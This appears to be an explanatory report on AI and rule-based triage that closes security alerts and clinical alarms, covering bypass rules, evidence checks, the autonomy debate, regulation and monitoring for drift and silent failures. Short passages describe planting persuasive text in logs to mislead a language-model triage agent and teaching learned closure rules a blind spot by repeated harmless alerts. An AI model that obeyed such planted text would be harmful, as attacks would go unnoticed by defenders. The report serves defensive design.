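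This is a good reason to close more alerts when the team is at capacity. It is also a reason to hire, since each extra review would cost $20 and prevent $90 in losses. In the meantime, the team can rank alerts by p × d × L, review from the top and record where it stops each day. Without that record, a growing backlog can raise the limit even though nobody decided to accept the risk.

### Alerts that always go to a person

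A bypass rule, which overrides the model's verdict, suits alerts where a miss would be very harmful, nobody can estimate p well, or people would discover a mistake too late.

| Ground for bypass | Security example | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Someone starts deleting the company's backups | A bedside monitor reports ventricular fibrillation |
| Little time to recover | A program is encrypting files on one machine after another | Oxygen saturation keeps falling in a sedated patient |
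| Unfamiliar pattern | A detection rule raises its first alert at this company | The heart trace is unlike any in the model's test data |
| Missing data | The machine stopped sending logs an hour ago | The heart trace shows a dangerous rhythm and there is no pulse signal |
| Critical asset or fragile patient | An odd login reaches the server that manages all accounts | A premature baby's heart rate drops |
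| Symptom or human report | An employee reports a login request she didn't make | A patient marks a faint on an implanted monitor |
| Repeated closures on one person or machine | The layer has closed five kinds of alert about one laptop today | The layer has hidden several short pauses from one patient this week |

Human reports deserve this treatment because they are evidence from outside the detector. If an employee denies making a login, the alert is much more likely to be real than other alerts for that type of login, but a model given only the logs can't take the denial into account. AccuRhythm has a similar rule for episodes linked to symptoms.

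Small risks add up when several alerts about the same device or patient are closed. If five alerts about one laptop each have a 0.2% chance of being real, each is below the 0.44% limit. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 1%. One person can review all five together for little more than $20, so the group should go to a person. In security, a rule for escalating groups should count different kinds of alerts, so that a nightly backup job that always raises the same alert doesn't trigger it. On a ward, repeats of the same alarm can be the warning sign, as with a series of short drops in oxygen.

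Bypass rules should run before the model processes the alert, and they should rely on information that an intruder can't easily change, such as the machine's role in the company's inventory. An attacker may mislead a language model by writing a persuasive explanation into a log, but this won't affect a rule that checks only which server is involved.

Too many bypass rules would again leave people with too many alerts to review. If the rules cover 3% of 10,000 daily alerts, people must read 300 a day, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. When one rule sends too many alerts, the team can fix the noisy detector or split the alert class into narrower ones.

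### Evidence that an alert is harmless

The triage layer should close an alert only if it has a record that explains the alert and that would probably not exist if the alert were real. A search that finds nothing doesn't meet this test.

AIDA, which has a similar requirement, averages 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Empty searches still caused problems. Tsegai and colleagues found ten attack alerts for which at least one of AIDA's searches returned no records. AIDA closed four of them, more than half of its seven misses.

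The alert's text often doesn't show whether it is harmless, either. Three of AIDA's seven misses had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the agent access to account roles, the purpose of each machine and records of approved maintenance. A Russian opinion article on AI investigators, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), gives the example of a new service that appears on ten servers at once. An agent can check this against an installation request, but not if engineers install software first and file the paperwork later.

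The evidence has to match the details of the alert. A request to install software on ten servers doesn't explain why the software also appeared on an eleventh. Times need to match too. Antipov warns that a server with a slow clock can lead an agent to put events in the wrong order and construct a convincing but false account.

At the bedside, good evidence might be a clean heart trace from another lead showing ordinary beats throughout the alarm, along with a pulse at the same rate, but a pulse alone isn't enough.

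According to Elastic, a security agent's most dangerous failure is a confident wrong answer that isn't based on a search. Ordinary software can guard against this by checking that each record the agent cites appears in the results of a search that ran. If any record doesn't, the alert stays open.

### When the evidence is unavailable

Missing evidence calls for different responses depending on why it is missing:

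| Situation | What the layer should do |
|---|---|
| A search fails | Retry or use another source, then escalate if that fails too |
| A search runs but finds nothing | Try another time window, address or account, then escalate if nothing explains the alert |
| Logs are arriving late | Wait, but only for as long as the delay could do no serious harm |
| A machine has stopped sending logs | Report the outage and send that machine's alerts to a person as one group |
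| The company doesn't collect the necessary logs | Don't allow automatic closing for that type of alert |

The last situation can result from cost-cutting. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say*, Yonni Shelmerdine of Vega Security says that some companies filter out important logs because cloud storage is expensive, and that no AI can make up for the lost data.

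The agent also needs an "uncertain" verdict, like the one in the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues tested. In a live system, an uncertain alert should go to a person with a list of what the agent couldn't find.

A bedside alarm can't wait for more searches. If a loose sensor cuts off the signal the software needs, the alarm should sound, and staff should get a separate message to fix the sensor.

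### Who may add a closure rule

A closure rule applies to alerts that haven't happened yet, so the person who proposes it shouldn't be able to approve it alone. In a SOC, an analyst might propose the rule, a detection engineer might test it, and the manager accountable for a missed attack would then approve it. In a hospital, nurses or equipment engineers might propose a change, and the unit's doctors would approve it.

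Other changes, such as a different cut-off, a new model version or an edit to an agent's instructions, can close just as many alerts as a new rule and need the same approval.

Software can suggest closure rules based on analysts' past decisions, but it shouldn't activate them. Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable method for making such changes without the risk of gradually hiding too much or creating blind spots that attackers control. For example, an intruder could set off a harmless version of an alert every day until analysts had closed it dozens of times. If the software learned to close that alert, the intruder could use the same technique in an attack.

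Before a rule takes effect, the team should:

1. Run it on the last 90 days of alerts and read a random sample of those it would have closed, plus any that came from confirmed incidents.
2. Stage an attack that resembles the harmless activity and check that the rule leaves the alert open.
3. Find out whether another detector would catch the same attack.
4. Run the rule in shadow mode for two weeks.

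The record should let someone who has never seen the rule decide whether it is still needed. For the antivirus upgrade discussed earlier, an invented record might look like this:

```
Closes:       "Important Scheduled Task Deleted" for Defender's own tasks
Only if:      the machine logged a Defender upgrade within 10 minutes
              AND all the deleted tasks came back
Reason:       each upgrade removes and restores these tasks
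Tests:        780 past alerts reviewed, none real
              deletion without an upgrade: left open
Other cover:  separate alert when Defender stops running
Proposed by:  tier-1 analyst      Approved by:  SOC manager
Starts:       1 March             Expires:      28 August
```

When a rule expires, its alerts should go to people again until someone renews the rule. Otherwise, rules tend to accumulate, as they have at SigmaHQ. Ninety days is a reasonable default expiry period, and 180 days may be acceptable when an independent record confirms every closure. A team with 200 rules on a 90-day cycle would renew about two a day.

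New rules need closer attention. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of Sophos says the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. During a sudden flood of alerts, a shift leader may have to add a rule without the usual tests. That rule should cover only the detector or machine causing the flood and expire within 24 hours.

### The dispute over full autonomy

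The main argument for closing more alerts automatically is that people already leave many unread. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* reports that the average organisation doesn't investigate about 28% of its alerts, and that 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved important. Antipov cites another Vectra survey, of 1,450 security specialists, in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed. The gap suggests that neither figure is precise, and Vectra sells detection software. But unread alerts are clearly common, and they can hide an attack just as wrongly closed ones can.

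*Thinking Fast and Slow in the SOC* (2026), an article a security company contributed to The Hacker News, gives figures to test the argument. It cites an analysis of 25 million alerts, according to which software can resolve 98% without a person. The same analysis estimates that a company with 450,000 alerts a year will have 54 real threats among those that look like noise. Reviewing all 450,000 at $20 each would cost $9 million. With d = 0.9, people would find about 49 of the threats, at roughly $185,000 each, which few companies would pay.

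Investigating every alert with an agent would be much cheaper, at about $50,000 a year using AIDA's 11 cents per alert. If the agent kept the 3.1% miss rate from its benchmark and each threat raised one alert, it would miss about two of the 54. Having people review everything it closed would then be worthwhile only if a missed threat cost more than about $5.9 million. With the 40.4% miss rate of the best ordinary agent in the same test, that threshold falls to about $460,000. The case for letting an agent close alerts alone therefore depends heavily on its miss rate, which few buyers have measured on their own alerts. The alerts that fool an agent may also be harder for people, which would lower d and make human review less worthwhile.

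Intezer's *Why the “AI SOC Agent” narrative misses the point* argues for the most autonomy. The company, which sells triage software, wants AI to decide every alert and escalate typically less than 4% of them. An article published by AFCEA, a military communications association, argues that a 20-minute wait for human approval could let an automated attack take over a network. That argument concerns responses such as disconnecting a server, which a company could let software do immediately while still requiring a person to close the alert. Antipov would restrict the power to respond and the power to close alerts more tightly than the power to investigate.

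Those who want a person involved in every closure cite the damage one mistake can do and the question of who is responsible for it. Stellar Cyber's Lisa Liu told Help Net Security that a single missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident", and the company keeps a human review step despite the 99.7% agreement it reports. Leehealey's *Humans, agentic AI and the SOC* quotes Keven Knight, the head of a security company, arguing that accountability for security decisions can't be transferred. Tsegai and colleagues also present AIDA as support for analysts rather than a replacement, and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

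A manager who approves a closure rule, sees its test results and can withdraw it is accountable for what the rule does, so accountability doesn't require a person to approve each closure. A person who approves hundreds of closures a day may add little. At Elastic, analysts clear most alerts with a single click. If software closed 98% of 450,000 alerts a year, spending one minute checking each closure would take 7,350 hours, about the work of four full-time analysts. Judging by Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict first might overlook nearly half of its misses.

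*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a working SOC where an AI assistant drafts a verdict and an analyst makes the decision. They reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the assistant, which had read a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background material as if it were on the machine. The analysts were plainly paying attention, but none of the seven tickets involved an attack that the assistant had dismissed, and comparing the verdicts can't identify attacks that both missed.

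Bono's trial comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. Analysts working alone caught 79% of malicious emails. If the agent missed 20% of malicious emails and closed everything it judged harmless, the agent and analysts together would catch 70%, a difference that could be due to chance, but analysts would find about three times as many malicious emails per minute. This is good evidence for letting software close reported emails that would do limited damage if missed, but not for letting it close alerts about a company's most powerful accounts, where even a tiny miss rate can do too much damage.

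For most teams, reviewing bypassed alerts and a random sample of closed ones, with the verdict hidden for the sample, is a better use of a person's time than approving every closure. Some products already let customers divide the work this way. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026) reports that customers decide where SentinelOne's software acts alone and where it waits for approval.

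### A policy for six kinds of alert

The policy below uses invented values for L and c, and sets d = 0.9. The second column gives the harm from one miss as a number of reviews (L ÷ c), so the same measure works for patients and computers without putting a dollar value on either. The last column assumes that the reviewers who check the sample also recognise 90% of real alerts.

| Alert | One miss is as costly as | Highest p for closing | Clean reviews needed |
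|---|---|---|---|
| An antivirus upgrade removes its own scheduled tasks | 250 reviews | 0.44% | 750 |
| An ordinary user logs in from a new country | 1,000 reviews | 0.11% | 3,000 |
| An account joins the most powerful administrator group | 100,000 reviews | 0.0011% | 300,000 |
| Oxygen saturation dips for less than 15 seconds on a general ward | 100 reviews | 1.1% | 300 |
| An implanted monitor reports short atrial fibrillation in a patient already treated for it | 200 reviews | 0.56% | 600 |
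| A bedside monitor reports ventricular tachycardia | No acceptable number | None | Not applicable |

The reviews must cover alerts that meet the closing conditions below. For example, 3,000 clean reviews of user-confirmed logins do not show whether alerts about unconfirmed logins are safe to close.

| Alert | Close only if | Send to a person if | Rule expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus upgrade | The machine logged an upgrade and all the tasks came back | Any task stays missing, or the upgrade log is unavailable | 180 days |
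| Login from a new country | The user confirms it on a registered phone and the login came from a company-managed device | The account has administrator rights, a mail-forwarding rule appears, or any check fails | 90 days |
| New member of the administrator group | Never | Always, with any matching change request attached | No closure rule |
| Brief oxygen dip | The reading recovers within 15 seconds | It is the third dip in an hour, or the patient is sedated or on breathing support | 180 days |
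| Known atrial fibrillation | The trace is clear, the episode lasts less than an hour and the heart rate is within the doctor's limits | The patient reports a symptom or the trace is too noisy to read | 90 days, or sooner if treatment changes |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Never | Always, with the alarm sounding at once | No closure rule |

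## What regulators and standards bodies require

Official documents on closing alerts vary in how binding they are. Laws and regulations bind everyone they cover, while accreditation requirements bind hospitals that want to stay accredited. Technical standards become binding mainly when a regulator or a contract refers to them, and guidance is only advice. The clearest limit on removing cases is in a US regulation for radiology software. However, the FDA, which issued that regulation, has also cleared software that hides heart-monitor episodes from clinics.

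### How the FDA cleared AccuRhythm

AccuRhythm reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. A letter from the FDA (2021) covers the first version, then named Zelda AI, for the LINQ II implant. In the accompanying summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor, Zelda AI ECG Classification System*, the predicate is the same implant without the filter.

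Medtronic supported the claim with bench tests rather than a clinical trial. The tests had to show that the software reduced false alerts for atrial fibrillation and pauses while retaining true ones. All results met the criteria, according to the summary, which gives neither the criteria nor the results. Two years later, the FDA (2023) cleared the filter for the older Reveal LINQ, this time with the filtered LINQ II as the predicate.

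Adding the filter didn't change the intended use in either clearance. It is still the implant's, for patients at risk of abnormal rhythms or with symptoms such as fainting. Neither clearance summary mentions AccuRhythm's bypass rules, so a clinic can't tell from the summaries whether Medtronic could drop a rule without a new review.

Both clearances come under 21 CFR 870.1025, the federal regulation for arrhythmia detectors and alarms. It defines these devices by the signal they give when an abnormal rhythm occurs, and that definition doesn't address software that withholds a signal.

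The 2021 clearance also included a plan for future changes. Medtronic may adjust the filter's threshold or retrain its network, but it may release a new version only after tests show better sensitivity or specificity and no decline in other measures. It must also lock each version before release, so the filter can't keep learning from live data.

"Maintained" may allow a small decline. Medtronic (2022) reported that the first release kept 99.3% of true atrial fibrillation alerts and the second kept 99.2%. The difference is one more hidden alert per 1,000 true ones and could come from different test data. The second release also removed many more false alerts.

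### Advice only, in Implicity's case

The FDA (2026) cleared the second version of Implicity's analyzer on 2 July 2026 for a narrower role. The software labels each episode either "normal rhythm or no sustained arrhythmia" or "suspected abnormality / artifact", and returns the label with the original heart trace to the clinic's monitoring platform. Clinicians are to use it "on an advisory basis only", together with the patient's history and symptoms. The intended use excludes ECG monitors and alarm devices, so it would not cover silencing bedside alarms. Hiding every episode labelled normal would arguably also go beyond advisory use, since nobody would compare the label with the patient's history.

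Implicity's summary contains the figures that Medtronic's lacks. The company tested the software on 2,659 episodes from 1,710 patients at 70 medical centres, none of which had supplied training data. To pass, the lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to reach a limit set in advance:

| Measure | Limit | Implants with a maker's AI filter | Implants without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal episodes kept | 92% | 98.3% (94.9–99.4%) | 94.3% (92.4–95.7%) |
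| Normal episodes recognised | 50% with a filter, 72% without | 61.6% (54.1–69.2%) | 75.6% (72.8–78.1%) |
| Unreadable recordings flagged | 65% | 87.8% (81.7–92.4%) | 73.3% (68.8–77.4%) |

Using the lower end of the interval makes software less likely to pass by luck. But software can still meet a 92% limit while labeling about one abnormal episode in 12 as normal.

Implicity based the limits on the study by Crespin and colleagues, in which the first version kept 98.6% of abnormal episodes from older Medtronic implants. The new version kept 93.1% of abnormal episodes from Medtronic implants without a manufacturer's filter. It recognised 72.3% of normal episodes, compared with 76% for the first version. The two tests used different recordings, so the new version isn't necessarily worse, but a finding of substantial equivalence doesn't guarantee an equal miss rate.

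The last row of the table covers recordings that specialists couldn't interpret, which the published study by Varma and colleagues left out. Among implants without a maker's filter, the software failed to flag about 27% of these recordings. It has only two labels, so it presumably called the unflagged ones normal. A clinic that wants a person to see every unreadable recording would need a separate check of signal quality.

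According to Innolitics, Abbott's filters for its Assert-IQ monitor also had to meet set criteria for keeping true episodes and reducing false ones.

### Radiology software may not remove a case

The US regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 covers software that looks for urgent findings in medical images and notifies a list of clinicians. Under the regulation, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". Software that removed a case would fall outside this class, and its maker would have to seek a different one. The regulation defines a type of product and does not ban removing cases in general.

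Some products, including Lunit's chest X-ray software as described on Innolitics, flag images for earlier reading without reordering the queue.

If triage software fails to flag a collapsed lung, a radiologist will still read the X-ray, though perhaps later. If AccuRhythm wrongly classifies a pause as false and no bypass rule applies, the clinic won't see the episode. The radiology regulation also requires more public evidence. Makers must show that triage is effective, for example through shorter times to review, and the labelling must report diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty.

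The clearance documents don't explain the difference in treatment. One plausible reason is that a doctor ordered every X-ray in the queue and expects someone to read it, whereas an implant already discards most of what it senses. On that view, AccuRhythm merely improves the detector. But it could still discard a patient's only recorded pause, and this reasoning doesn't explain why the public summaries omit the miss rate.

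According to comments by the American College of Radiology, a manufacturer asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt certain radiology AI, including software in this class, from part of its premarket review. The exemption alone wouldn't allow the software to remove cases, because the class definition would still exclude software that does so.

### What American hospitals must write down

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, require an accredited hospital to identify its most important alarms. The hospital must consider the risk to patients if nobody responds, but also whether an alarm is unnecessary and adds to alarm fatigue. For the alarms it identifies, it then needs written policies on:

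- appropriate settings
- when staff may disable an alarm or change its limits
- who may set the limits, change them or turn them off
- how staff monitor and respond to alarms
- how staff check that each alarm works and that people can detect it

The Joint Commission's alarm requirement doesn't mention AI, and it sets no maximum number of alarms or acceptable miss rate. A hospital that lets software silence alarms should treat silencing an alarm as disabling it, and its policy should name the person who may approve or change the software's cut-off. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the goals replaced an earlier set without adding requirements, so an existing alarm policy is a reasonable starting point.

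Two other goals could help a hospital find alarms that software silenced by mistake. A committee must review resuscitation cases, and it could check whether software had silenced an earlier alarm. The hospital must also assess the risks of one high-risk process at least every 18 months, and it could choose its alarm software for that assessment.

The Joint Commission's requirements are conditions of accreditation, and McDermott's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026* notes that they go beyond Medicare's own conditions for hospitals. Hospitals still have reason to meet them because, as Dinsmore's *Joint Commission Mandates Nurse Staffing as National Performance Goal for 2026* explains, accreditation gives hospitals "deemed status" for Medicare and Medicaid. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI have also published guidance on the responsible use of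 AI, but it is not binding.

### Pausing, silencing and delaying under IEC 60601-1-8

IEC 60601-1-8 describes how medical alarms should behave, but according to BSI's *Medical electrical equipment*, it doesn't specify which events should trigger an alarm or what priority each should have.

The standard distinguishes between pausing an alarm for a limited time and turning it off indefinitely. Either can apply to the sound alone or to the whole alarm. A nurse can also put an alarm in a third state, "acknowledged", which stops the sound until the problem ends or a set time passes. The IEC (2020) amendment specifies that acknowledging affects only alarms active at that moment, so a new alarm still sounds.

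Acknowledgement without a time limit can be dangerous. If a nurse acknowledges a low-oxygen alarm at 86% and the reading then falls to 70%, the alarm could stay silent because the original problem never ended. A companion document from the IEC includes recommended wording for prohibiting untimed acknowledgement.

Some software silences an alarm before anyone hears it, without any action by a nurse. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006) uses the term "intelligent alarm system" for an alarm system that makes logical decisions without an operator. It has clauses on what manufacturers disclose about such systems and about delays, and another on logging.

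A delay can be a legitimate way to reduce false alarms. Har-El's *General guidance*, a copy of the standard's advisory annex, lists techniques that include waiting to confirm that an alarm condition "remains valid" and displaying a symbol when an algorithm can't classify the data. Standards for particular devices may set stricter limits, such as 10 seconds for American heart monitors.

The 2020 amendment also distinguishes two kinds of remote notification. A "distributed alarm system" confirms delivery at each step or raises a technical alarm if delivery fails. A "distributed information system" isn't guaranteed to do either, so it isn't meant to be relied on to alert staff to danger. The children's heart ward studied by Pater and colleagues switched off bedside sound and relied on phones. A ward that does this needs a distributed alarm system.

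The amendment counts an alarm as actionable if a panel of experts would agree that it was. This is a better basis for measuring misses than the test Klopfenstein and colleagues used, which was whether staff responded.

### Europe's two laws

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Software that monitors vital signs falls in class IIb if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. In both classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence or quality system. Implicity's *ILR ECG Analyzer, the new artificial intelligence algorithm* (2022) lists the analyzer's first version as class I, the lowest class, under the previous directive. The current regulation would probably put the same software in a higher class.

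The regulation also requires patient monitors to have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration in a patient's health. A maker that added software that silences alarms would have to show that the monitor still met this requirement with the software switched on. After sale, makers must keep collecting safety data and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

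Staff can't reverse a decision they can't see, so keeping closed alerts in a list that staff can review and reopen fits Article 14 of the EU AI Act much better than deleting them. The article doesn't require a person to approve every closure. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. The EU has been revising the timetable for high-risk systems and the Act's overlap with medical device law, so hospitals should check the current consolidated text for dates.

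A SOC's triage layer will usually fall outside these high-risk duties. The Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

### Security rules focus on incidents

In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate, the American agency CISA and partner agencies published *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs playbooks automatically. The guidance advises organisations to get accurate alerts from the SIEM before automating responses. It warns that poorly designed automation can act against normal activity, and it presents SOAR as support for human responders rather than a replacement. The guidance is advisory and deals more with automatic responses than with closing alerts automatically.

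The main binding rules concern incidents and logs. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law, requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. American listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The payment-card industry's PCI DSS standard, which binds companies through contracts, requires them to review certain logs daily, use automated tools for that review, and keep logs for a year.

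None of these three requires a person to read every alert. Wrongly closing an alert can still cause compliance problems, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. After a breach, the company may have to explain why its monitoring was adequate, and a record showing that it tested its rules for closing alerts would be useful evidence.

### How process plants control suppression

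Refineries and chemical plants have faced the same problem for decades, and their alarm standard, ISA-18.2, is more specific about suppression than the security texts above. It separates three methods:

- **Shelving:** An operator silences an alarm temporarily, and the system brings it back when the time runs out.
- **Suppression by design:** Approved logic silences an alarm when the state of the plant makes it meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off.
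- **Out of service:** Staff remove an alarm from use under a controlled procedure, usually for maintenance.

Operators can display a list of suppressed alarms, and the plant restricts who may shelve which ones. The standard also recommends a target of zero alarms suppressed outside the approved methods.

Shelving would suit many temporary problems in a SOC. An analyst could silence a faulty backup alert for eight hours, and the night shift would see it on the list of shelved alerts. Suppression by design resembles a closure rule with a verifiable cause. A model that closes alerts based on a score fits neither method well, because nobody approved the conditions for each closure in advance.

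### What each text allows

| Text | Force | Permits | Rules out | Leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AccuRhythm clearances | Binding on the maker | Removing alerts classified as false | Continuous learning after release | Whether to ask for a review of hidden episodes |
| Implicity clearance | Binding on the maker | Labelling episodes as advice | Use in alarm devices or as the sole means of diagnosis | How clinicians weigh the label |
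| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Binding on the maker | Notifying clinicians about urgent images | Removing cases from the queue | Who receives notifications |
| Joint Commission goals | Accreditation condition | Disabling alarms under a written policy | Having no policy for important alarms | Limits, delays and the acceptable miss rate |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Technical standard | Pausing, silencing and delaying alarms | Relying on unconfirmed delivery to warn staff | Alarm limits for each patient |
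| Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | Software the maker has shown to be safe | Patient monitors without suitable alarms | Alarm policy within the intended use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, once it applies | Automatic decisions under human oversight | High-risk systems that people can't override or stop | How many closed alerts to review |
| SIEM and SOAR guidance | Advice | Automation that supports responders | Nothing | Which alerts to close |
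| NIS2 Directive | Binding through national law | Automatic closure | Late reports of significant incidents | The method of triage |
| ISA-18.2 | Technical standard | Shelving and approved suppression | Suppression outside approved methods | Which alarms to suppress, and for how long |

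## Running the layer and catching its mistakes

After testing and approval, a triage layer should start with a single class of alert. A good first choice is a class where a miss would do little damage and an independent record can confirm the harmless cause, such as the antivirus upgrades discussed earlier. If a team switches on several classes in one week and then confirms fewer real alerts than usual, it can't tell which class is responsible.

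### Switching on one class at a time

In a SOC, the software can close a random part of the class and leave the rest to analysts. The steps might be:

| Week | Share the layer may close | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Analysts can find and reopen closed alerts |
| 2 and 3 | 50% | Reviews and seeded alerts give results like those in shadow mode |
| 4 onwards | About 99% | The other 1% still goes to analysts, unmarked |

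The early steps limit the damage from mistakes that testing didn't reveal. Suppose an attack raises five alerts and the layer wrongly classifies all of them as harmless. If the layer may close only a random half of the alerts in that class, the chance that it closes all five is about 3%. If it may close 99% of the class, the chance is 95%.

The last 1% should look like the other alerts in the queue. Analysts then judge them without knowing the layer's verdict, and if one is real, someone can still act on it.

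Closing alarms at random wouldn't work at the bedside, because nurses need to know how an alarm will behave. A hospital can instead start with one alarm type on one ward, on a weekday morning when the equipment engineers are there to help.

### Reopening closed alerts

The record of each closed alert should include the original alert, the evidence and the version of the rule or model that closed it. If an update turns out to be faulty, the version shows which alerts it closed. Suppose a bad update ran for three days on a layer that closes 900 alerts a day. Restoring the old version may take minutes, but that doesn't reopen the 2,700 alerts already closed, and reading them all at five minutes each would take 225 hours. The team can instead run the old version on them and read only the ones it would have escalated. If there are 100 of those, the work takes about eight hours.

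Reopened alerts should go straight to a person, since the layer might close them again.

### Limits that halt automatic closure

Some problems need a response before anyone has time to investigate. Separate software should watch for them and send the affected alerts to people. The limits below are reasonable starting values, which a team should adjust to its own history.

| Warning sign | Limit | What stops |
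|---|---|---|
| Unusually many closures in an hour | Twice the highest hourly count of the past 90 days | Closure of that class |
| Failed searches | 5% of searches in an hour | Closure of every class that depends on that source |
| A closed seeded alert | One | Closure of that class |
| An unusual share of closures | A full day outside the range seen in shadow mode | Closure of that class |

Only a person should be able to restart the automatic closing of alerts. Alert text may come from an intruder, so the whole layer must treat it as untrusted.

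A halt is useful only if people can handle the extra alerts. Suppose a team of four analysts receives 1,000 alerts a day, and the layer closes 900 of them. At five minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take 83 hours, but the analysts have 32 working hours between them, enough for 384 alerts. The team therefore has to decide in advance which alerts to read first and which can wait.

A security team should rehearse working without the triage layer every three months by switching it off for half a day, to see how fast the backlog grows and whether analysts still know how to handle alerts they rarely see. On a ward, it's safer to restore one alarm type at a time, with extra staff present, because bringing back all the filtered alarms at once could cause staff to miss some.

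### When a quiet day means a broken route

If alerts stop reaching people, the queue gets shorter, so the failure can look like an improvement. The team can estimate how likely a silence is to occur by chance. If a source sends an average of six alerts an hour and they arrive independently, the chance of a silent hour is e^(−6), or about one in 400. The chance of two silent hours in a row is about six in a million. Real alerts tend to come in bursts, so silences are more common than these figures suggest. For a source that sends one alert a month, a quiet week is normal, so it needs a regular test alert that has to reach someone's screen.

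A fault that loses only some alerts is harder to notice. In Philips's mobile heart monitoring service, patients wear a monitor at home that sends heart recordings to software called the Monitoring Service Application, and cardiology technicians review the events and report to the patient's doctor. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* states that some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia that an algorithm had already identified, and some met the criteria for notifying the doctor.

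The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) says that the Secondary Analysis step was switched off. It lists 41,282 customers and gives the cause as "use error". Philips' *MCT update* describes the problem as a software configuration issue that the company itself discovered. The FDA knows of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem, although these reports don't prove that the missing events caused the harm.

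The automation recognised these heart rhythms and then failed to deliver them, so a more accurate detector wouldn't have helped. A test event might not have revealed the fault either, if it took a route that still worked. A more reliable check is to compare counts for every type of event and every route:

events received = events closed + events sent to people + events still waiting

If the software received 500 episodes of ventricular tachycardia in a week and technicians have a record of only 430, someone needs to find the other 70.

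Philips had kept the recordings, so it could offer to reprocess them. It wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. Doctors could choose which patients' data to reprocess, but any urgent events found would appear in a summary report, without the usual urgent notification.

### A transmission limit that acted as a filter

The Zio AT, a heart-monitoring patch made by iRhythm, could transmit only 100 events that the patient marked and 500 that it detected automatically, according to the FDA's warning letter to the company, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023). The patch kept recording after reaching a limit, but in the cases the letter describes, the doctor didn't receive later events until the final report.

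The automation here only counted events, regardless of how serious they were, so it affected the patients with the most events first. A patient whose patch detected 100 events a day would reach the automatic limit on the fifth day, while one with five a day might never reach it. Many false detections from a poor signal could also use up the limit.

iRhythm expected patients to reach the limit only rarely, but complaints showed that it happened more often. The company had known of complaints since at least 2019. The ones that inspectors reviewed included two deaths and significant abnormal rhythms that doctors hadn't heard about, though the letter doesn't establish that earlier transmission would have saved either patient. Doctors saw a small notice on a report when a patch was near the limit, but the instructions didn't mention a limit or explain what to do. iRhythm argued that this was a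 design limitation rather than a defect.

According to the letter, heart recordings also became unavailable when a patient's registration was incomplete. The system collected them, but nobody could read them. iRhythm had known about this since 2017, and inspectors confirmed 39 examples.

The monitoring system automatically created follow-up tickets that could have helped iRhythm find such problems. But staff didn't review these tickets for complaints, because the company didn't consider them a problem. After the inspection, iRhythm searched 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years and filed 13 reports with the FDA. The FDA found that this search had missed two reportable malfunctions.

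*FDA recall Z-0183-2023*, AI Analytics' copy of the record of iRhythm's correction, describes new labelling that states both limits. Operators of any triage layer should look for similar caps, such as a maximum number of alerts an agent may analyse per day. Alerts above the cap should go to people, and the software should report when it reaches the cap.

### Drift, old rules and copied mistakes

A triage layer can get worse even if nobody changes it. This is called drift, and it happens when the alerts or the events behind them no longer resemble the data used to build and test the layer. For example, a software update might rename a field that a classifier relies on, or a ward might start taking patients straight from heart surgery.

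A change in the share of alerts closed or in the model's scores is an early warning sign. More blank fields or failed searches can also point to a changed log format. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of alert filters report how performance declines over time. After a known change, the team should replay its archive and return the affected classes to shadow mode.

A new patient group can increase the number of missed alarms without changing the miss rate. Suppose a layer misses 3% of real alarms and the ward has 100 real alarms a week, so it misses about three. If sicker patients bring the number of real alarms to 300, the same layer misses about nine, and staff may no longer find it acceptable.

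A suppression rule becomes outdated when the harmless cause of the alerts it closes disappears. For example, a rule might close every alert from the address of the company's test scanner. If the company retires the scanner and gives the address to a laptop, the rule will close alerts about attacks from that laptop. A rule may be outdated if it closes nothing for two months and then starts matching again, or if it matches a machine that wasn't on the network when the manager approved it. Expiry dates help, but the team should also delete a rule as soon as its reason no longer applies.

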